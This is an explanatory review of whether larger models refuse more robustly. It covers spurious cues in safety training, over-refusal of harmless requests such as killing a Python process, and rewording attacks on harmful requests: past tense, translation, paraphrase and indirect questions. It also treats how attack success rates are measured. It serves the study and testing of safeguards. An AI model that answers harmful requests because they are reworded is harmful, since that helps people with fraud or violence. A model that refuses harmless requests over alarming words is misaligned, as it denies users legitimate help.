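# How model size and compute affect the robustness of language model refusals to rewording and attack

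## What is being measured, and what counts as scale

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Further training makes them helpful and teaches them to refuse some requests. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Developers rely on refusals to keep models from helping with fraud, weapons or computer break-ins.

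Refusals depend partly on wording. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took prompts that eight models had answered and appended one alarming word unrelated to the request. Refusals rose in all eight models. The question is whether larger models are less likely to refuse because of wording instead of what the user is asking for. If they are, developers can expect this weakness to fade as models grow; otherwise, they have to change how they teach refusal.

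Researchers count several kinds of failure and use "scale" for at least five different quantities, so a single graph of failures against model size is not enough to settle how scale affects the robustness of refusals.

### How a refusal comes to hang on a word

Safety training is the training after pretraining that teaches a model which requests to refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe its simplest form. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, then adjusts the model to reduce a weighted sum of errors:

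α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests)

Raising α puts more weight on refusing. No term in the sum represents intent, so any feature that the harmful examples share can help the model reduce its error. Such features could include harmless phrases, such as "create a video" and "can you help me" in a harmful request for help with a fake testimonial video.

To see what models learn from such phrases, Xue and colleagues cut the harmful parts out of their training requests and gave the harmless remainders to an uncensored variant of Llama 3, a model from Meta. Before safety training, the model refused 3.6% of them. After training on the harmful requests alone, it refused all of them, and with α at 0.2 it still refused 71%. The study used small open models and one narrow set of requests, so a commercial model may not show an effect this large.

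Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often one that contains alarming words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 such requests, such as a question about killing a Python process (stopping a running program). The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text, reduced full refusals to 14% without any change in model size.

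The problem here is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. Relying on one is called a shortcut. A standard example from text classification is the SNLI dataset, for which crowd workers read a sentence and wrote one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true, and one that contradicted it. A quick way to write a contradiction is to add "not". According to *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), a written sentence in SNLI that contains a negation is a contradiction 58.4% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that never saw the original sentence. It still chose the right label for 67% of cases, because negation and similar habits of the writers were clues to the label.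 A model that learns "negation means contradiction" will score well on SNLI but fail on true sentences that contain "not".

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies the idea to refusal. The spurious cues include words such as "exploit", which are common in safety training data but also appear in innocent questions. According to the paper, a stock refusal is such a simple target that the model learns to rely on these cues before it learns to recognise harmful intent.

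A model whose answers depend on wording is not always relying on a shortcut. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3, an OpenAI model, fully answered one technical question about pyrotechnics but refused another that asked for the same facts in blunter terms. The paper attributes the difference to the intent each phrasing implied. A human expert might react to tone as well. A test can show that a model uses a spurious cue only if the wording changes while the intent stays the same, and someone has to check that the intent did not change.

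### Plain requests, reworded requests and attacks

The simplest safety test puts a list of harmful requests to a model in plain words and counts the refusals.

A test of consistency under rewording keeps the intent of each request and varies its wording or language. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared four rewordings of each of 370 harmful requests in advance and gave every model the same text.

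In a test of resistance to attack, a person or program searches for an input that makes the model give the harmful answer, often learning from each failed attempt. The input does not have to look like ordinary language.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a model that answers every request is perfectly consistent under rewording but fails the other two tests. Researchers also test for over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would pass all three tests but be useless. The original Mistral 7B chat model fully refused only two of Röttger and colleagues' 250 harmless questions, but it also complied with more of the set's unsafe requests than any other model tested.

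Averages can also hide inconsistency. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 14.9% of the plain requests and to a smaller share under each of the four rewordings. But different requests failed in different forms, so 27.8% of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one of the five forms (plain or reworded). Anyone comparing only the averages would miss this and conclude that rewording did no damage.

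A model that does well on rewording tests may still do badly under attack, because a rewording test tries a few ordinary ways of asking, while an attacker may try hundreds of inputs and needs only one to work.

### Five quantities that go by the name of scale

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and "7B" in a model's name means it has seven billion of them. To isolate the effect of size, researchers usually compare models within a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes that one developer has released under the same name and generation.

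Pretraining compute is the amount of calculation used to pretrain a model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, estimate it as 6 × training tokens × parameters, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A small model can use more pretraining compute than a much larger one. The largest model of Pythia, an open research family, has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it used roughly 2 × 10²² operations. The smallest model of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family has half a billion parameters. If it was trained on all of that family's 18 trillion tokens, it used about 5 × 10²² operations, more than twice as many as the Pythia model, though it is one twenty-fourth the size.

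General ability is how well a model does on ordinary benchmarks. Ren and colleagues took models' scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most. For chat models, this dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored higher on it than Falcon with 40 billion.

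The compute used to answer a prompt grows with the length of the reply, including any reasoning the model writes first. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate it with the standard approximation of 2 × parameters × tokens, so a 7B model that processes 250 tokens performs about 3.5 trillion operations. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, study this compute separately because a developer can increase it without retraining the model. In their view, larger pretraining runs had brought limited gains in robustness, if any, unless developers added adversarial training (training on attacked inputs).

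Attack compute is the computation an attacker spends on one target input. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine one model that fails on the first attempt and another that fails on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts scores both as total failures, although the second took ten times the effort. Counting operations fixes this but introduces another distortion, because the count includes running the target. Ten attempts on a 70B model require about ten times as much target computation as ten attempts of the same length on a 7B model, even if the larger model is no harder to attack successfully.

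When the attacker is also a model, its capability matters as well as its budget. The capability gap is the difference in general benchmark performance between the attacking model and its target.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains the harmful answer. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether a reply counts as a success. Judges make mistakes, and Pal found in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) that they can make more on the replies of small models.

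For classifiers, which sort text into categories, the attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) stress that only correctly classified inputs should count, and they likewise test refusals only on requests that the model refused before the attack. Otherwise, a weak model's ordinary errors would count as successful attacks, and larger models would look more robust merely because they are better at the task.

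The number of attempts matters as much. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual figure is the share of goals reached, regardless of how many attempts were made at each. If a single attempt works with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. They criticise a published comparison that set one attack's best result out of 392 samples against a single sample for its rival. In their own experiment, they gave 160 supposedly harmful requests to the 7B chat version of Llama 2 without applying any attack. They sampled 50 replies to each request at a very random setting and reached a success rate of 83%.

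The attack success rate also can't be found by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of Zhou and colleagues' plain requests and gave harmful answers to 14.9%. The remaining replies, about one in seven, were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Newer training deliberately makes such replies more common. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 to raise the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, which rewards replies that give the safe part of an answer. A model trained this way may refuse less often without doing more harm.

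### Why log-odds

Models of different sizes usually start from different failure rates, measured as the share of harmful requests each one answers.

| Invented model | Plain requests | Under attack | Rise in points | Ratio | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 2% | 12% | 10 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| Smaller | 12% | 50% | 38 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

The attack seems to affect the smaller model almost four times as much when measured in percentage points, but it affects the larger model more when measured as a ratio. Neither comparison is fair, because a small effect barely shows in percentage points when a model starts near zero, and a model that starts at 12% can't rise by a factor of more than about eight before reaching 100%.

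The log-odds of a rate p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is −3.89 for 2%, −1.99 for 12%, and zero for 50%. The larger model's rise from 2% to 12% is a change of 1.90, and the smaller model's rise from 12% to 50% is a change of 1.99. On this scale the attack had nearly the same effect on both models, and they differ in their starting rates. Pal uses log-odds to compare models for this reason.

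On this scale, small judging errors can change the result a lot when rates are low. If half of that 2% were the judge's mistakes, the true starting rate would be 1% and the larger model's shift would grow from 1.9 to 2.6. Percentage points are still the better measure of how many harmful answers reach users.

### What each side predicts

The case for scale is that models rely on shortcuts because they understand poorly. A larger model generalises better, so it should rely less on a crude signal like an alarming word. Ren and colleagues describe a strong version of this argument, in which a truly superintelligent system would not fall for trivial tricks and scaling alone would solve robustness. They also give the counterargument that attackers improve along with defenders.

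A different objection is that a model can recognize a harmful request and still answer it. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) changed only the grammatical form of harmful requests and got more harmful answers. Yet the models' internal states still distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as well as before, though with only around 70% accuracy in both cases. If models have this information but don't refuse, better understanding may not make their refusals more robust.

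Ren and colleagues also compared test scores across 26 chat models. Accuracy on one set of deliberately tricky sentences rose with general ability, with a rank correlation of 82%, while resistance to three kinds of attack on refusals tended to fall, with correlations from −28% to −43%. The first result is weaker support for scale than it looks. Another of their tests, which alters the text of ordinary language tasks, had a correlation of 66%, against 62% for the unaltered tasks, so it mostly measured general ability. The negative correlations don't isolate the effect of size either, since the models came from many developers with different safety training.

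If scale reduces reliance on cues, then among models with equal safety training, larger ones should be less affected by rewording and attacks on them should succeed less often. If it does not, both measures should stay flat as models grow, or depend on the training recipe regardless of model size. Inverse scaling, in which larger or more capable models do worse, would be even stronger evidence against the claim that scale helps.

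"Equal safety training" is hard to establish for released models because developers seldom disclose enough about their training. Even in a laboratory, the term is ambiguous, because the same number of training examples uses more compute on a larger model. Attack success is also the less direct of the two tests. Some attacks work only on a model able enough to follow the attacker's instructions, and Zaremba and colleagues saw cases where attacks initially became more likely to succeed as the model did a little more thinking.

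## Model size and reliance on spurious cues in ordinary language tasks

The clearest evidence that scale improves robustness comes from tasks unrelated to safety, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In these tasks, researchers know the right answer, can plant a cue themselves and can give models of different sizes the same data. If larger models ignore the planted cues, they might also ignore alarming words in harmless requests.

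### Why a larger model should need cues less

In a set of 1,000 training reviews, one word might point to the right label 950 times and to the wrong label 50 times. A model that can't represent what a review means can fit all 1,000 only by relying on the word and memorising the 50 exceptions, which won't help it with new reviews. A model that can represent meaning can get all 1,000 right with a single rule. Because training reduces error, the exceptions shift this model from relying on the word to relying on the meaning. More parameters and more pretraining text should give a model better representations of meaning, so a larger model should need fewer exceptions to make this shift.

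The argument goes back to 2020, when pretrained models such as Google's BERT were replacing networks that learned each task from scratch. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) found that pretrained models lost less accuracy than older networks when the test data differed from the training data. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu et al., 2020) looked for the reason and found that pretrained models generalised from a few counterexamples, which are training cases where a spurious cue gives the wrong answer.

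Both groups also found limits. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that larger pretrained models were not necessarily more robust than smaller ones. Tu and colleagues found that when counterexamples were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models without pretraining. The imaginary reviews show why. If the word gives the right label all 1,000 times, a model makes no errors whether it follows the word or the meaning, so the training data give it no reason to prefer the meaning. It will probably learn the easier rule, which is usually to follow the single word.

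For refusals, the counterexamples would be harmless requests that contain alarming words and harmful requests that don't. Xue and colleagues trained their model only on harmful requests, so it had no harmless counterexamples to learn from.

### Having knowledge and using it

The best recent evidence that scale helps comes from a test with no planted cue. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of things, such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked each model for the two lengths separately. If a model gives the right lengths but picks the wrong river, it has the knowledge but didn't use it.

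The models' direct comparisons often contradicted the numbers they gave separately, and the numbers ranked the pairs correctly much more often. Direct comparisons improved with size, from barely above chance in the smallest models, but the numbers didn't improve in step. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but were still worse at comparing. The larger models' advantage in comparing therefore can't come from better knowledge alone.

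Lehmann and colleagues tested whether three cues were also guiding the answers: which item the question mentioned first, which was more famous, and which had a name that often appears alongside words like "longest". They built a balanced set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. For each cue, they then divided a model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means that the cue had no influence.

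Order was the strongest cue in every model. For Qwen3 1.7B, the ratio was almost 2. If that model was right half the time overall, its accuracy would be about 67% with the favoured order and 33% with the other. Fame had ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25 and word association about 1.05 to 1.15, and both effects persisted at every size. The model's own numbers had more influence in larger models, with a ratio of around 1.5 in the largest. The researchers warn that these ratios depend on a model's accuracy when the cue points the wrong way, so they are a poor basis for comparing models.

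Their stronger evidence concerns when a model uses its own numbers. They kept only the comparisons in which the answer matched either the model's numbers or a prediction from the cues, but not both. In larger models, the answers that matched the numbers tended to come from pairs whose numbers were far apart, where even rough knowledge is reliable. The average distance between the numbers differed between the two groups of answers by 0.79 standard deviations at 32B and by only 0.04 at 1B. Larger models also tended, sensibly, to rely on cues when their numbers were inaccurate.

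The abstract contrasts 32B models, which used their numbers selectively, with 7B to 8B models, which didn't. In the body of the paper, the researchers say only that "the smallest models" lack the effect, and they quote figures for 1B and 32B. The contrast between 1B and 32B is therefore well supported, but the one between 8B and 32B is less certain. However, they show separately that Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B often followed cues that contradicted their own good numbers.

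The case for scale conflates a model's ability to use meaning or knowledge to reach an answer with its disposition to do so when a cue is also available. Llama 3 8B could rank rivers by length but often didn't use that knowledge when a cue was available. Klerings and colleagues' findings about models' internal states suggest that refusals may have the same problem.

A model's disposition can also change while its size stays the same. When Lehmann and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before answering, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points and the gap between large and small models narrowed.

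### Cues in the examples that a prompt supplies

More capable models are better at finding patterns, including false ones. The clearest demonstration uses worked examples in the prompt, from which a model can learn a task without further training.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest received 99 entries and awarded prizes to 11. In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, a player has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, takes the bet and wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so taking it was a mistake despite the win. Human checkers agreed with the labelled answer on every question they sampled.

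Before this question, the prompt gives ten correctly answered examples. In all ten, good bets won and bad bets lost, so the examples fit two different rules. A model can learn the intended rule, which is to work out the bet's average result, or an easier one, which is to check whether the bet won.

Small models scored around chance, but scores fell below chance at roughly 10²² operations of training compute. A model that couldn't do the task would guess and get about half the answers right, so a model that is reliably wrong has found the false pattern and is following it. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the small models avoided below-chance scores only because they could neither do the task nor detect the pattern.

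At larger scale, some of the trends reversed. Accuracy in Google's PaLM family fell and then rose strongly, and GPT-4 did well. Two other families, OPT and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, showed signs of recovery, while the decline remained strong in the models from DeepMind and Anthropic. The PaLM and GPT-4 results give some support to the view that scale helps, because these models followed the intended rule even though nothing in the examples favored it. GPT-4 is weaker evidence than PaLM for an effect of size, since it was unclear whether the version OpenAI tested had received further training from human feedback.

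Another winning task inserted "not" into 300 multiple-choice questions, which reverses the right answer. Small models again scored near chance. Many families fell below chance at about the same compute, as though the "not" were missing, and most of these were still getting worse at their largest size. The task required models to use a small word that changed the meaning, but with greater scale they more often answered the original question instead.

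In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave each model four worked examples of a task, such as labelling reviews positive or negative, and added a meaningless cue to the examples with one of the labels. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same cue to test items with a different label, so a model that relied on it would get these items wrong.

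The table averages their results for OPT, an open model family from Meta, over three sets of reviews and one set of offensive and inoffensive posts.

| OPT model | Accuracy without the cue | Points lost to the word | Points lost to the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 84% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7B | 83% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7B | 87% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13B | 90% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but the averages support this only for the 13B model with the word as the shortcut. In that case its score drops about twice as much as any other model's, and the drops don't rise steadily with size among the three smaller models. When the shortcut is the sentence, the average drop is nearly the same at every size. On one set of product reviews, the sentence lowered the 13B model's score the least, by 35 points compared with 49 to 59 for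 the others.

The higher starting accuracy of the 13B model explains only part of this. On one set of film reviews, the sentence shifted the log-odds of a right answer by 2.7 for the 13B model and 1.4 for the 1.3B model. On the product reviews, the shift was 2.2 for the 13B model and 2.6 for the 1.3B model.

The same researchers also compared two sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Adding the cue word lowered the larger model's score by an average of 34 points and the smaller model's by only 1. But the smaller model scored 50% to 52% without the cue. It couldn't do the task, so its small loss isn't evidence of robustness. This problem recurs whenever a comparison includes very small models, because if a model can't do a task, its score has little room to fall.

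Both experiments show that reliance on cues need not shrink over a range of model sizes in which general ability clearly improves. For OPT, a tenfold increase in parameters raised ordinary accuracy by six points but gave no protection against the cue. Neither experiment shows that reliance on cues keeps growing with size.

### Cues learned in training

Refusals come mostly from training, so experiments that plant cues in training data are a closer match. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, created seven kinds of cue. For one, they inserted "honestly" into restaurant and shop reviews, never in one-star reviews, always in five-star reviews and sometimes in the rest. Subtler cues included a formal or casual style and imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway. They trained each model on such data, then tested it once with the same pattern and once with the pattern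 reversed. The difference between the two scores shows how far the model relied on the cue.

When the pattern reversed, BERT's score fell by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over twelve combinations of cue and dataset. The drop was 0.11 for Llama 2 7B, 0.16 for Llama 2 13B and 0.15 for the newer Llama 3 8B. BERT has only about 110 million parameters, so its larger drop suggests that scale helps, although Llama also differs from BERT in design and in the amount of training text.

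The comparison within Llama 2 is less favourable to the larger model. The 13B model lost more than the 7B model in eight of the twelve combinations, about the same in one and less in three. On the reviews, it lost more with both kinds of style cue, 0.10 against 0.03 for formal or casual style and 0.13 against 0.05 for literary style.

Most of the difference between the two averages comes from the word "honestly" in reviews, where the 13B model lost 0.56 and the 7B model lost 0.04. The researchers did not mark the 0.56 loss as statistically significant, which suggests that the result varied a lot between runs. Without this combination, the averages are 0.13 and 0.12. Nearly doubling the size of Llama 2 therefore seems to have made no reliable difference.

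Llama 3 8B had more and better pretraining data than Llama 2 7B, but it relied more on literary style and on a review's comments about an irrelevant quality of the product. In a task about how a beer felt in the mouth, where the irrelevant cue was its smell, Llama 3's score fell by 0.23 and Llama 2's by 0.03. Zhou, Tang and colleagues suggest that a better model may notice subtle features that a weaker one misses. If so, improving a model can end its reliance on one cue while making it able to use another.

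In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) also varied the training method. They further trained instruction-following Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine flawed datasets, with the flaw affecting either 10% or 90% of the examples. The methods included supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy good answers, and KTO, which trains it on answers marked as good or bad.

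One of their datasets closely resembles careless refusal training. The task was to answer questions about a document, and in the flawed examples the preferred reply was always "no answer". Accuracy changed as follows when the share of flawed examples rose from 10% to 90%.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 44% to 12% | 28% to 22% |
| 8B | 48% to 13% | 30% to 7% |
| 70B | 47% to 7% | 34% to 31% |

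The largest model's performance fell the most with supervised fine-tuning but the least with KTO, where the 8B model's fell the most. Both columns cover the same models and the same flaw, so anyone who had used only one method would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about size.

Other flaws did little damage at any model size. When correct solutions to arithmetic problems nearly always contained certain irrelevant words, accuracy under KTO stayed within a percentage point of its earlier level for all three models. Shuieh and colleagues say that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive, which is consistent with their figures.

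### Does accuracy depend less on wording in larger models?

A planted cue tests for one known shortcut. Researchers can test many features at once by rewording or reformatting ordinary test questions, keeping the right answer the same, and measuring how much accuracy changes. This doesn't reveal which features a model relies on.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, stray punctuation, irrelevant context and paraphrases to six multiple-choice tests. They recorded the largest fall in accuracy for each type of change, then averaged these falls. In the samples they checked, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer them.

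Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, studied models that answer questions about images. They wrote the answer options in 48 equivalent formats, such as "A." or "(a)" before each option, and kept the order of the options from affecting the result. Their figures below give the difference between the best and worst format on one test.

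| Model family | Study | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Romanou and colleagues | 8B: 11.5; 70B: 5.7 | Falls |
| Qwen3 | Romanou and colleagues | 4B: 4.6; 8B: 6.6; 32B: 3.6 | Rises, then falls |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Rosenthal and colleagues | 7B: 9.1; 32B: 2.7 | Falls |
| Gemma 3 | Rosenthal and colleagues | 4B: 3.9; 27B: 5.9 | Rises |
| GPT-5.2 | Rosenthal and colleagues | nano: 4.2; mini: 4.2 | Flat |

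The largest improvements come with greater model size, and they are substantial in both Llama and Qwen2.5-VL. But size is a poor guide when comparing models from different families. Qwen3 4B lost less than both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5, which lost 5.1 points when Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study of 22 models that read both text and images, likewise found that models in the same family had similar sensitivity to wording, and found signs that training data were responsible.

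Most of Llama's improvement was on changes such as stray quotation marks and added context. Typing errors and similar damage to words lowered scores by 9.4 points at 8B and still lowered them by 7.1 at 70B. Paraphrases lowered the open models' scores by an average of 1.2 points or less at every size. However, a language model wrote these paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

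As with Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies to harmful requests, a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. To capture this, Romanou and colleagues divided the variance in a model's right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance within a question when its wording changes

In most of the open models, large and small, roughly half of the variance was within questions. In the two commercial models, the share was above a quarter. The researchers take this as evidence that the problem persists across model sizes.

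That conclusion is right about the share of variance due to wording, but it can hide an improvement. The total variance of right and wrong answers is p(1 − p), where p is accuracy. It is 0.24 for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.09 for one with 90%. If wording accounts for half the variance in each case, it contributes 0.12 in the first model and 0.045 in the second. Rewording therefore changes the more accurate model's answers much less often.

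*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports a result that fits this account. Sadrieh trained small and large Llama and Qwen models on several phrasings of each task and measured how much the score on a single example varied with the phrasing. With the best training methods, this variance was about 0.06 for models of roughly 1 billion parameters and below 0.03 for the 8 billion parameter models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Sadrieh retrained all the parameters of the small models but trained only a small added set for the large ones.

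Other measures from the same work are less encouraging. The average gap between the best and worst phrasing narrowed from 0.29 to 0.22 as Llama models got larger, but widened in Qwen. Sadrieh also cites Cao and colleagues (2024), who found that the spread of scores across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.156, between the 7B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2, although average performance improved. The 70B model scored 45 points lower with its worst prompts than with its best.

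Why should wording matter at all to a model that represents meaning? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the internal states that two prompts with the same meaning produce. They show that, to a first approximation,

change in the log-probability of the right answer ≤ sensitivity to the internal state × distance between the two states

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. If the model drew these prompts together, the distance would shrink and the answer could hardly change. The result weakens the assumption that learning language automatically brings equivalent wordings together. It provides little evidence about the effect of scale, because the largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters. The large distance also sets only a high upper limit on how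 much the answer can change, so the actual change may be small.

### The version of the case for scale that survives

Reliance on spurious cues does not consistently fall or rise with scale. It did not fall for OPT with planted triggers, for Llama 2 with cues in its training data or, over a wide range of compute, for several model families on Hindsight Neglect. However, PaLM recovered with further scale, the largest models that Lehmann and colleagues tested used their knowledge more sensibly than the smallest, and two model families became much less sensitive to the format of a question as they grew.

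The evidence better fits a conditional version, in which larger models are more able to use meaning, and are more likely to do so when something makes it a better guide than the cue, such as counterexamples in the training data or reliable knowledge that conflicts with the cue. When the cue works just as well as meaning on everything the model has seen, a larger model may become better at using either. PaLM's recovery suggests that enough scale can sometimes lead a model to use meaning even then, but the 70B Llama model's drop to 7% shows that 70 billion parameters do not guarantee it.

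Refusals are a hard case for this conditional version. Pretraining contains a great deal of text in which a model has to get the meaning right to predict the next word, and that helps with rivers and reviews. The developer decides later which requests the model should refuse, and teaches this with far fewer examples. A larger model may understand that a question about killing a Python process is harmless and still have learned from those examples to refuse questions about killing.

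Unlike the simple version, the conditional version therefore predicts that size should help most when safety training includes many harmless requests with alarming words and many harmful requests in mild language. Where such examples are missing, models of the same size trained on different safety data should differ more than models of different sizes trained on the same data.

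## Tests that reword a whole harmful request

If safety training leaves a model relying on a request's wording, the model should refuse some harmful requests in one phrasing and answer them in another. Rewriting the whole request tests for this more thoroughly than changing one word or wrapping the request in a published attack template.

Two early projects showed that wording could matter a lot. SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2025), includes rewrites of its requests in several styles, and models complied more with the persuasive ones. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) put harmful requests in the past tense, and attack success rates rose sharply on several models. Their rewrites also turned commands into questions, so either change could have caused the increase. Klerings and colleagues later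 tested the two changes separately and found that the question form raised success rates on its own and the past tense raised them further.

### Keeping everything but the wording fixed

Zhou and colleagues ran the most careful test of this kind. It uses 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, covering physical harm, computer crime, fraud and violence. Whatever wording the model receives, the judge decides whether the reply would help with the act in the original request.

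The four rewordings of each request are a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. In some earlier studies, the model under test had to translate or rephrase the request itself. A model that does this badly, or refuses to do it, looks safe for the wrong reason. Zhou and colleagues used machine translation for three of the four versions because it never refuses. They needed a language model to write the indirect questions and chose DeepSeek-V3, one of the five models they tested.

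All five models received these texts at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. Claude, whose developer had no model in the test, judged the replies. On 185 replies, its labels for harmful answers agreed with a person's at a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.92 on English replies and 0.82 on Chinese ones. If the judge had been much less accurate in Chinese, some of its errors would have been counted as flips by the models.

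The judge also checked whether each rewrite kept the intent of the original request. It approved 92% of the paraphrases and 94% of the translations and mixed-language versions, but only 82% of the indirect questions.

To measure how often the label changes when nothing is reworded, Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times each. DeepSeek-V3 phrased its reply differently in 98% of the repeats, but no label changed from safe to unsafe for either model.

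### Different requests fail in different wordings

No single wording drew the most harmful answers from every model. Zhou and colleagues compared four rewordings with the original wording on five models, making 20 comparisons. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found six reliable differences, five of which were decreases in harmful answers. The only increase was for GPT-4o-mini, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 7.6% to 13.5% with the Chinese translation. The comparisons could detect only changes that went mostly in one direction, so they may have missed smaller effects.

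The damage to refusals appears when the wordings are considered together. The table's first four columns of figures are percentages of the 370 requests, and the last is the log-odds shift from the original wording to any of the five.

| Model | Harmful answer to the original | Worst single wording | Any of the five wordings | Safe originally, unsafe in another wording | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
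| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 0.4 |

Between 5% and 13% of the requests drew a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other wording. For every model, the share of requests that drew an unsafe response in at least one wording was higher than the share for the worst single wording. The gap was 3.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and reached 12.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

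Five wordings give a model five chances to fail, so the share of requests that fail at least once is inevitably higher than the failure rate for a single wording. If the failures had been independent, 26% to 58% of requests would have failed at least once. The observed range was 12% to 28% because many of the same requests failed in several wordings. A request's content therefore still strongly affects whether the model fails, and wording decides the borderline cases.

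The test included a smaller and a larger model from each of OpenAI and Google, although neither company discloses their sizes. GPT-4o gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o-mini, both in the original wording and in all five together. The log-odds shift was the same for both models, so GPT-4o was safer overall but equally sensitive to wording.

Google's pair is easier to compare because both models started at about 15%. Rewording exposed 5.4% of requests in Flash and 13.0% in Pro, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Pro was also less consistent, refusing some wordings but not others for 39% of requests, compared with 29% for Flash and 15% to 18% for the two OpenAI models.

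Zhou and colleagues also reworded the 250 harmless requests from Röttger and colleagues' set in the same way and measured the share that a model answered originally but refused in another wording. This was 6% for both OpenAI models, 14% for Flash, 10% for Pro and 18% for DeepSeek-V3. Pro, Google's larger model, was therefore less stable than Flash on harmful requests but, if anything, more stable on harmless ones.

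### Flips without any rewording

A model can also change its answer by chance, and a fair comparison has to subtract those changes. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured them in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices) at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

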